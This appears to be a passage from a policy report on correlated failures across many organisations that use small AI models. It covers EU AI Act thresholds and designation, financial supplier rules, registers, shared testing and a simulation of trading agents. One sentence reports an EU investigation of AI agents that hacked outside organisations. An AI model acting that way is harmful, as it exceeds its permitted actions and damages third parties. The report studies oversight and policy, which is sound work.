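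The same report linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. People who delegated more were no less likely to say that they were learning from AI. Anthropic cautions that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill, and the Polish endoscopists might also have said that they were learning.

Anthropic's data partly contradict the idea that organisations simply delegate work to cheap models. Opus, then its most capable widely available class, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks. The March report found that API customers' use of Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour a person would earn for the same task. Customers evidently pay for capability when the work is valuable, as expected from the insurer's arithmetic. Routine decisions are usually lower-paid work, but these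 reports don't give separate figures for them.

The share of delegated work that goes to small models is unknown. Anthropic's figures cover one company and sort its models by class, without giving their size or training compute. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the whole market, and records from providers such as OpenRouter don't cover models that organisations run themselves.

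## Legal duties that reach models below the thresholds

An organisation that uses a small model to make decisions still has legal duties, and so does the company that built the model. The EU AI Act covers the developer of every general-purpose model, and other laws cover particular uses of AI whatever the model's size. But nearly all of these duties concern one model, one product or one user at a time, so thousands of organisations could each obey the law and still fail at the same time.

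### EU duties on every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose under the AI Act if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundred times lower than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and is roughly what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Even Qwen3-0.6B, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, is above it. The criterion is only indicative. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well, and a model above it doesn't if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech.

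The company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name is its "provider". Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must describe how the provider tested the model, but the provider doesn't have to run any particular safety test or find out how many people use the model.

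Providers of open models that qualify for the open-source exemption only need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, and must publish the model's parameters, its architecture, and basic information about what it can and can't do. A provider loses the exemption by charging for access, limiting the licence to research, or requiring extra permission from companies with many users.

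Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a condition of the last kind, for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems not to qualify for the exemption, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a standard open-source licence, seem to qualify. The difference matters little for now because both families were released before August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make such models comply.

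The guidelines also allow the provider of a distilled model to exclude the compute used to train the larger model it imitates, though the provider must count the compute used to generate private training data. A small model distilled from one trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore gain much of that model's ability and remain well below the EU threshold.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

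A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Qwen3-8B, that would be:

(1/3) × 1.73 × 10^24 ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is enough compute to train all of the model's parameters on another 12 trillion tokens. A software company that fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of medical records would use about a millionth as much. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion. A fine-tuner that meets it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk under the AI Act.

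Nearly all companies in a chain of derivative models therefore have no duties as model providers, though they may have some as sellers of finished products. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute.

### The power to designate a widely used model

The Commission can impose the AI Act's full systemic-risk duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the relevant text, lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and performance in tests. The other two are its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000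 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

This is a weak form of reach-based designation, because the presumption settles only one of seven criteria and doesn't classify the model by itself. The Act also seems inconsistent. It lets the Commission designate a model for "an impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, yet it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model lacks those capabilities and so can't pose systemic risk. The EU's Court of Justice might have to decide which provision prevails.

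Designation would also require the provider to evaluate the model, protect it from cyberattack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but these duties were designed for a different problem. Even under the Code of Practice, the provider would not necessarily have to assess the risk of ordinary users failing together. Incident reporting would probably be the most useful duty, since one company would be collecting evidence from many users.

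There is no confirmed case of the Commission using this power. A claim that it designated three models in May 2026 is unconfirmed, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published that August, mentions no designation. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal document had given low priority to the criteria for designating models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public.

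### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, including those below the EU threshold. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and finally order the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a procedural regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission must first let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. An order to withdraw an open model would not affect copies already in use.

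*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Its public warnings have been about frontier companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who told providers in September to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking both companies for details in November.

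These are sensible priorities for a small office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until the office grows, it is unlikely to spend much time on models below the threshold unless someone complains. Companies that build on a model can now complain about its provider through a dedicated channel.

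### Laws on how organisations use AI

The AI Act also regulates uses of AI, regardless of the model's size. Since February 2025 it has prohibited a few practices, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives a longer list of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, credit scoring, marking exams and controlling critical infrastructure. Companies that sell systems for these purposes will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems, called deployers, will have to oversee them.

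The EU's duties for high-risk AI are probably the ones that affect small models most, but they have not started. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. National authorities, which will do much of the enforcement, are also behind. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

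From December 2027, before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. They will send the results to a national authority on a standard form, which the Commission published in draft in November. If deployers had to name the base model on the form, an authority could count how many relied on the same one.

Other EU law already covers some of these decisions. For example, data protection rules generally give people the right to human review of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

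In the United States, Maldonado points to three state laws that apply to how AI is used: Colorado's statute on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), California's ADMT rules, and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. The Illinois amendments, in force since January 2026, bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Colorado's first law on the subject, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

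California's rules cover technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. From January 2027, a business must tell people in advance that it uses such technology, explain a decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $27 million in yearly revenue, handle personal data on at least 100,000 Californians, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A small landlord or clinic would usually be exempt, even if thousands of others used the same model. California's separate ban on discrimination by automated hiring tools applies to much smaller employers.

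### Critical suppliers in finance

Financial regulators come closest to measuring how many organisations depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. EU supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms rely on and could not easily replace. They can inspect suppliers they designate as critical, recommend changes, and penalise those that refuse to cooperate.

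Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Supervisors can therefore reach some AI services through the cloud companies that host them.

The UK's critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and that month the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

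Both regimes deal mainly with interruptions to a service, such as outages and cyberattacks. When banks run an open model on their own computers, there is no supplier that could go offline, and the main danger is that the model keeps running and gives many of them the same wrong answer. A bank's register might also omit the model if the bank accepted a licence without signing a service contract.

### One open model behind 50,000 organisations

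Suppose a company outside the EU releases an open base model with 8 billion parameters, trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Two hundred software companies fine-tune it and sell the resulting models to 50,000 small organisations. Of these, 10,000 use them to sort job applications, 2,000 are small banks that use them to score borrowers, and 38,000 use them to answer customers or summarise documents. The table shows what each law would require if all 50,000 organisations were in its jurisdiction.

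| Law | What triggers it | Who has duties in this example | Must anyone add up the total risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP and general ability | The developer needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The fine-tuners have no model duties. | No |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model | Only in part, by the developer after designation |
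| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | The purpose of the system | From December 2027, the sellers of the hiring and credit products and the 12,000 organisations that use them | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | 10^26 FLOP | Nobody | No |
| State laws on automated decisions | The type of decision and, in California, often the size of the business | Mainly the employers and banks, though many are too small for California's ADMT rules | No |
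| DORA | A financial firm's contracts, and how many firms rely on a supplier | The 2,000 banks must register their software suppliers | Supervisors assess dependence on suppliers, but not shared errors |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designation by the Treasury | No supplier, until the Treasury designates one | The same as under DORA |

The 38,000 organisations that use AI for ordinary office work have few duties specific to AI. In the EU, customers must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. General laws, such as data protection law, still apply to all 50,000 organisations.

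Suppose that universities change the layout of their diplomas, and the model fails to recognise the new ones. All 10,000 employers then reject the same qualified applicants. Each software company sees a fault in its own product, and a careful company fixes it. Under the EU rules, national authorities would supervise these companies, while the AI Office would supervise the developer of the base model. Reports could therefore go to dozens of authorities, and no company would be required to work out that the faults had a common cause.

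The 50,000 organisations are five times the number in Annex XIII, but they are customers of the software companies and none has registered with the developer, so the presumption might not apply. On a broader reading, putting a model on a public site makes it available to every business registered there. That reading would cover this model, but also thousands of others that hardly anyone uses.

### Choosing among the remedies

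The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the model in the example but not Llama-3.1-8B, which took about 7.2 × 10^23. Covering both with a round number would mean lowering it to 10^23, which is already the Commission's test for any general-purpose model. Yet according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is based on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers will have these duties, and hundreds of models could exceed even the present threshold within a few years.

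Maldonado argues that an over-broad definition acts as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and blurs the distinction that justifies exceptional rules. Puri compared the computation needed for legitimate work and for misuse, and found that low limits also tend to burden ordinary users first. A lower threshold is also poorly suited to correlated failure, because it would add many little-used models and the tests would still examine each model separately.

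Designation by reach targets the problem more directly, but it requires counting users. A company that hosts a small model can count its business accounts, but the developer of an open model usually has only download counts, which don't show how many businesses use it. Qwen3-8B has 63 million downloads. If 1% of those came from separate businesses, and a fifth of those businesses were in the EU, the model would have 126,000 business users there. If only 0.05% did, with the same EU share, it would have 6,300, too few to trigger the presumption. Automated downloads alone could easily account for a difference of that size, and neither figure includes customers who use the model through another company's product.

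Designating an open developer could also shift its duties to smaller firms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU that clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model is generally not the model's provider there, and a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. A developer that expected designation could therefore exclude the EU from the licence for its next model. Any of the two hundred software companies that still used that model would take on the duties, despite having fewer staff and knowing less about how the model was made.

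Maldonado prefers laws on use for harms from deployment, and these laws don't require counting users. Frontier laws would stay separate, and Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update the definition they use. The two kinds of law could refer to each other where their subjects overlap.

Laws on use are well suited to harms such as discrimination because the organisation that uses a hiring tool knows what it is for, and these laws can apply to models far too small to meet any compute threshold. But they can miss crude automated systems. The AI Act, for example, generally excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover an averaging scheme like Robodebt.

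Checks under a frontier law cover one model's capabilities, and checks under a law on use cover one organisation's decisions, so a flaw shared by 10,000 employers could pass both. Cross-references between the laws would not help unless one of them required information on how many organisations relied on the same model. Small employers are also the least able to test the model themselves.

Oversight of critical suppliers starts from that question, but it covers only finance, and only suppliers with contracts. Extending DORA's registers to every clinic and employer would heavily burden those with only a handful of staff. It would be cheaper to ask the two hundred software companies which base model each product uses and how many customers it has. A regulator could then add up the customers for each base model without counting downloads, though it would miss organisations that run the model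 themselves.

A lower compute threshold looks like the least useful of the four remedies against correlated failure. Laws on use are a better foundation, and regulators could use reports from software companies to find where many of those uses depend on one model. The Commission could then reserve designation for the few most widely used models. It already has the legal power to do this, but it would need to make clear that wide use can justify designation even when a model's capabilities are ordinary, and to ask providers to test for shared failures as well as dangerous capabilities.

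## Measuring and reducing correlated failures across many deployments

The Commission would need evidence of shared failures before it could designate a model because its users might fail together. No company has that evidence, since each sees only its own product. A supervisor would have to gather it from many companies and compare the results.

### Registers of base models

A register would record each product's purpose, number of customers, and base model, including the version. It would be most useful after someone found a fault. If one hiring product began rejecting a new style of diploma, the supervisor could look up the other products built on the same model and warn the companies that sell them.

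However, dependence is only loosely related to failure. One developer's fine-tuning may remove a flaw that another's leaves in place, and products built on unrelated models can make the same mistakes. Entries also go out of date when a company switches models, and a company may not know which model its supplier used. Provenance testing could catch some wrong entries, but only in products that accept the test prompts.

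A public register could also help attackers. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model becomes an attractive target when the gain from an attack grows with the number of systems that depend on the model but the resources needed don't. So a supervisor would probably have to keep customer numbers confidential.

### The same test for every product

A shared test set would show whether products fail on the same cases. A supervisor could send 5,000 invented medical records to 200 products and note which products fail on each record. Suppose each product fails on 5% of the records. If the failures were independent, about ten products would fail on a typical record, and more than 25 almost never would. A record that 120 products fail on therefore needs investigation. If the register lists the same base model for nearly all 120, that model is the likely cause. If the products use many different base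 models, the record may just be hard, which a doctor could judge by reading it.

A test for correlated failures has to cover finished products, because fine-tuning, filters and other software can all change the result. It should also cover any second AI system that checks the first one's work. The Gradient Institute warns that reviewers built on nominally different models can have the same blind spots, so adding more of them doesn't catch a shared flaw.

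Rare triggers are the main weakness. If one input in 10,000 sets off a flaw, a test needs about 30,000 randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

Test writers can improve the odds by choosing unusual cases, but they can only choose kinds they have thought of. They would also have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers could train their products to pass a published test.

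### Joint failure exercises

Financial authorities use exercises to study how well organisations cope when many products fail at once, which even a perfect test of the products wouldn't show. Participants in the Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test supplied data, attended workshops on how they would respond to a disruption, and worked with the Bank to analyse the operational, financial and confidence effects. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the Bank also published planning tools, examples of barriers to effective responses, and a list of factors that make a scenario more severe. The UK also has a market-wide exercise called SIMEX, which Sam Woods, a deputy governor of the Bank, described to FF News as a chance for the whole banking sector to practise together.

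These exercises can reveal problems that organizations miss when they plan separately. In its 2022 test, the Bank of England found that firms might be unable to restore some services until a disrupted third party had recovered. AI failures could cause similar problems. Suppose fifty clinics each plan to send urgent scans to one regional hospital if their AI software fails, and the hospital can take scans from only ten. Each plan looks adequate on its own, but an exercise would expose the shortage. It would also help a regulator estimate k, the factor by which clustering makes each failure worse.

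Interest in such exercises is growing. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In a letter to G20 finance ministers that the FSB (2026) published in August, he called for strong recovery capabilities and resilience among critical technology providers. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that Bailey also told firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology, and said firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from blank machines ("bare metal").

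Bailey's immediate concern was that frontier models could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper, so the letter also supports watching the largest models. Preparing for a shared failure is useful whatever its cause. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, an FSB speech, describes how a Google Cloud failure in London, which did not involve AI, disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

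All these cases involve systems that stop working, which people notice quickly. A model that keeps running but gives thousands of organisations the same wrong answer needs a different exercise. Organisers could insert wrong answers into a copy of each participant's system without warning staff, then measure how long staff take to notice and how many decisions go through in the meantime.

### Pooled incident reports

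Real failures can reveal flaws that nobody thought to test for. Suppose 200 software companies each receive an average of one complaint a month about a certain type of error, and a shared fault raises that average to 1.3. No company would notice, because its own monthly count often varies by more than 0.3. But the total across all companies rises from about 200 to 260 a month. If complaints are usually independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 14, so the rise is more than four standard deviations.

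The reports need a date, the product, the base model and enough detail to group similar errors. They also need to include minor incidents, since each complaint in this example would seem trivial on its own. But people can't complain about errors they don't know about, and most rejected job applicants never learn why they were rejected. News coverage can also produce a burst of complaints about a fault that has been there for years. A cluster of complaints is a reason to run the same test on all the products involved, which could confirm or rule out a shared flaw.

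### Oversight at the point of use

Suppliers could provide some of this information automatically. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy published in September, examines twenty ways to supervise inference, or running a trained model. Six monitor use, seven verify what a system did and seven restrict it. Ansari argues that existing compute thresholds ignore inference even though developers can get more from a model by running it repeatedly or giving it tools.

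Commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen of the twenty mechanisms. They count the tokens in each request, identify the customer's account, filter outputs, limit how fast customers can send requests and suspend access. Others are years away. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, for example, still takes far too much computation for large models.

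The figure of fifteen is evidence that the parts exist, but they may not satisfy a regulator. Ansari based the ratings mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surveyed Amazon's service less thoroughly. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them exactly the same rating as Ansari. Ansari also found that none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself.

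The largest gap for aggregate risk is in the coverage of open models. Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a limitation of the ratings. No provider counts requests to these models or can suspend them, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, although controls in the surrounding platform may survive. Small open models are the easiest to run this way, so the tools are weakest for many of the models below the thresholds.

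Even in hosted models, shared faults can be hard to investigate and fix. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so an investigator who learned of a slow-developing fault six months later might find no records. Longer retention would help the investigator but reduce users' privacy. An emergency shutdown would itself cause a simultaneous failure across every customer's system. Moving customers back to an earlier version would usually be safer, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

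### Kohli's simulated market

Measurement only helps if a supervisor knows what to change. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a single-author paper from October, is the only direct test of remedies so far. It simulates AI agents that manage investments for clients by trading 20 large American shares, with underlying returns taken from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades.

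An agent's view has a part that all models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. If h is the client-specific share of the variation and c is the share of the rest that is common to all models, then for a very large number of clients:

Effective number of investors = 1 / {(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H]}

H is the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of the providers' squared market shares. It is 1 if one provider has every client and close to 0 if there are many small providers. Kohli took H = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. With h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, the clients' views vary like those of about 2.0 independent investors. If H were 0, that number would rise only to 3.5.

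The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment with a handful of models. If c were 0.3, the result at today's concentration would hardly change, with the clients equivalent to about 2.2 investors, but the result with perfect diversity would change more, to 5.6. Chatbot usage is also only a stand-in for the market in investment agents. Kohli used companies' spending on models instead and calculated an effective number of 2.7.

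Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day fall in the share index, caused by the agents' trades, that only the worst 1% of cases exceeded. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market and 1.41% when they managed 5%. Agents that checked their rules daily and traded immediately produced about 1.5 to 2 times as much extreme selling as a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client monthly.

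Kohli then tried various remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in extreme selling (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly across ten providers | 0% (±5) |
| Stagger each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit agents' share of daily trading | −35% (±4) |
| Vary the risk rules from client to client | −52% (±6) |
| Combine staggering, the limit and varied rules | −63% (±4) |
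| Add ten equal providers and more personal advice to the combination | −62% (±8) |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The limit on trading took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on 0.7% when combined with varied rules and slower trades, because those measures had already prevented most of the rush. Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combination reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70%.

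### Why the risk rules mattered more than the models

Changing providers had no effect because agents mostly act on their views by selling some shares to buy others. Suppose a million agents wrongly conclude that banks will do better than oil companies, and each sells $1,000 of oil shares to buy bank shares. Oil shares fall and bank shares rise, but the agents' net sales are zero. For the whole market to fall, agents have to sell more shares than they buy.

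Risk rules make them do that. Half of Kohli's agents had a volatility target, which reduces a client's shareholdings when prices become less stable:

Proportion of normal holdings to keep = target volatility / current volatility

The proportion never exceeds 1. With a target of 12%, an agent keeps three-quarters of its shares when volatility rises from 12% to 16%. A million clients who each held $60,000 in shares would together sell $15 billion. The total would be the same whether the agents used one language model or ten, because they all apply the same formula to the same market data. Kohli's other main rule halved a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

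The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets and other settings reduced extreme selling by 65%, compared with 19% for staggering trades. When every agent had the loss rule, staggering trades reduced extreme selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. A supervisor would therefore need to know which rules the agents follow, which a register of base models alone would not include.

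Provider diversity helped when a single provider failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents false, pessimistic information for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the false information, concentration made little difference. In that case, the combined remedies roughly halved the price fall, from 1.22% to 0.64%.

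Kohli also replayed past crises. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined remedies. In the slower 2008 crisis, they would have slightly reduced the total fall, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings to test whether supervisors could detect the danger in advance. An index based on the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling, while provider concentration explained none. The comparison favours the index, because Kohli derived the index from the same rule for price movements that governed the simulated markets.

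The same approach could measure the effective number without revealing any client's trades. Each company would put its clients' net trades on a common scale and report only the sum. If S is the total for a day and N is the number of clients, then:

Effective number = N² / average of S²

If a million clients trade independently, their buys and sells mostly cancel out. The average of S², where S is the number of buys minus the number of sells, is then about a million, and the effective number of independent clients is a million. If they all make the same trade, S is a million or minus a million and the effective number is 1. Adding random noise to the totals would protect individual clients' privacy. With ten million clients, the noise did not impair a trading limit that relied on those totals, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the limit on an extra 23%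 of days. The method suits agents that trade often but would work badly for flaws that are rarely triggered.

These results are a good reason to examine risk rules, but not yet a basis for regulation. Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models. There is also no large body of data on real agents' trades to check them against. Traders who expected the agents to sell could make a fall smaller by buying, or larger by selling first. The simulation also leaves out bonds and less liquid assets.

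The finding about providers shouldn't be applied to hiring either. A trading agent that rates one share poorly usually buys another, but an employer's software harms an applicant simply by wrongly rejecting them. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, far fewer applicants were left without any interview when employers used different models.

### Prevention and the shared floor

Kohli's results seem to conflict with Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that only preventive limits on shared dependence lower the floor. In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients across providers did not change market-wide selling, but staggering and limiting trades during a crisis reduced it.

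Much of the conflict arises because the studies examine different harms. Nagaraj and Lee's proof that monitoring can't help applies only to irreversible actions that no reviewer can stop in time. A large sale of shares is different, because an agent that spreads the sale over five days can cancel whatever it hasn't yet sold. Varying the risk rules, the most effective single remedy in the table, is also preventive, since the companies choose the rules before any crisis.

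The two papers also assume different common causes. Suppose common risk rules contribute 8 units to the shared floor and a common model contributes 2. Replacing the model with ten equally popular, unrelated ones would cut its contribution to 0.2 and the floor from 10 to 8.2. Using ten unrelated rules instead would cut the floor to 2.8. If the contributions were reversed, changing models would be the better remedy. Under this account, both papers would support varying whatever makes the systems act together.

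Logs from real agents could show which case applies. For each large sale, a company could record whether a risk rule or the model's own assessment prompted it, and a supervisor could compare the records after a sharp fall in prices. To test irreversible actions such as instant payments, researchers would need to repeat Kohli's experiment with trades that agents can't spread out or cancel. If delays and limits failed in that experiment, Nagaraj and Lee's claim would look much stronger.

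### Insurance as a warning sign

Insurers have a financial reason to look for shared failures, because many claims at once could bankrupt them. An insurer needs more capital to cover customers whose losses occur together, and will usually charge them more. A supervisor could therefore use insurance prices to detect correlation that no individual customer can see.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen explored this in *The AI resilience challenge* (November 2026). According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, they interviewed 50 experts and distinguished concentration, where organisations share a provider or model, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways. They sorted AI risks into four zones:

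- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability
- systemic risks whose scale and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance.

Risks can move between zones. For example, a hidden flaw in a popular base model might start in the last zone and move to the second once someone identifies it. The report treats higher premiums, lower coverage limits, new exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early warnings. It advises companies to map their AI dependencies beyond direct suppliers and to test whether they can switch to alternatives.

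The report is useful for showing what worries insurers, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Thirty-six of the 50 interviewees were executives at Zurich, which sells insurance against these losses and would benefit if governments adopted the public-private schemes the report suggests for the largest losses. The university isn't fully independent of the company either. Karolin Frankenberger, the St. Gallen professor who spoke for the report, had welcomed a collaboration with Zurich Insurance Group (2025) a year earlier.

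Other warnings come from companies with similar interests. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a paper in which the reinsurance broker says that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods.

The market's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Allen (2026), who doesn't work for an insurer, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are retreating from AI, and proposes four government measures to build a stronger market. But Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI, without adding exclusions. An insurer may also raise prices because it fears lawsuits or has too little data, so a limit on total payouts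 for losses traced to one model would be a clearer sign that it was worried about correlation.

### The costs of diversity and reporting

Using several models can mean using worse ones. Suppose the best model gets 2% of decisions wrong and the next best gets 4% wrong. If half of all organisations switch to the weaker model, the average error rate rises to 3%, or 10,000 extra mistakes in every million decisions. As with the choice between one well-tested base model and several ordinary ones, the extra mistakes are worth accepting mainly where people can't correct errors later.

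Organisations also have little reason to pay for diversity that mainly protects others. Nagaraj and Lee show that when failures can spread between organisations, each organisation invests too little in prevention, and that the shortfall grows the further a failure can spread. This is an argument for regulation, though not necessarily for requiring different models.

Having systems act at different times is often cheaper than using different systems. If CrowdStrike had released its faulty 2024 update evenly over 24 hours and still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, the update would have crashed roughly 460,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. Developers of hosted models could also release new versions gradually. But this would delay urgent security fixes, so a supervisor would need to allow exceptions.

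Reporting to a register burdens small developers most. If it costs $5,000 a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 5% for one that earns $100,000. A supervisor could exempt companies with few customers and limit the form to the base model, the purpose and the number of customers. It could also reserve common tests and joint exercises for uses where simultaneous failures would do the most damage. The register would miss many deployments if thousands of exempt companies sold products built on the same model, but the supervisor could estimate their number by surveying a random sample of small companies.
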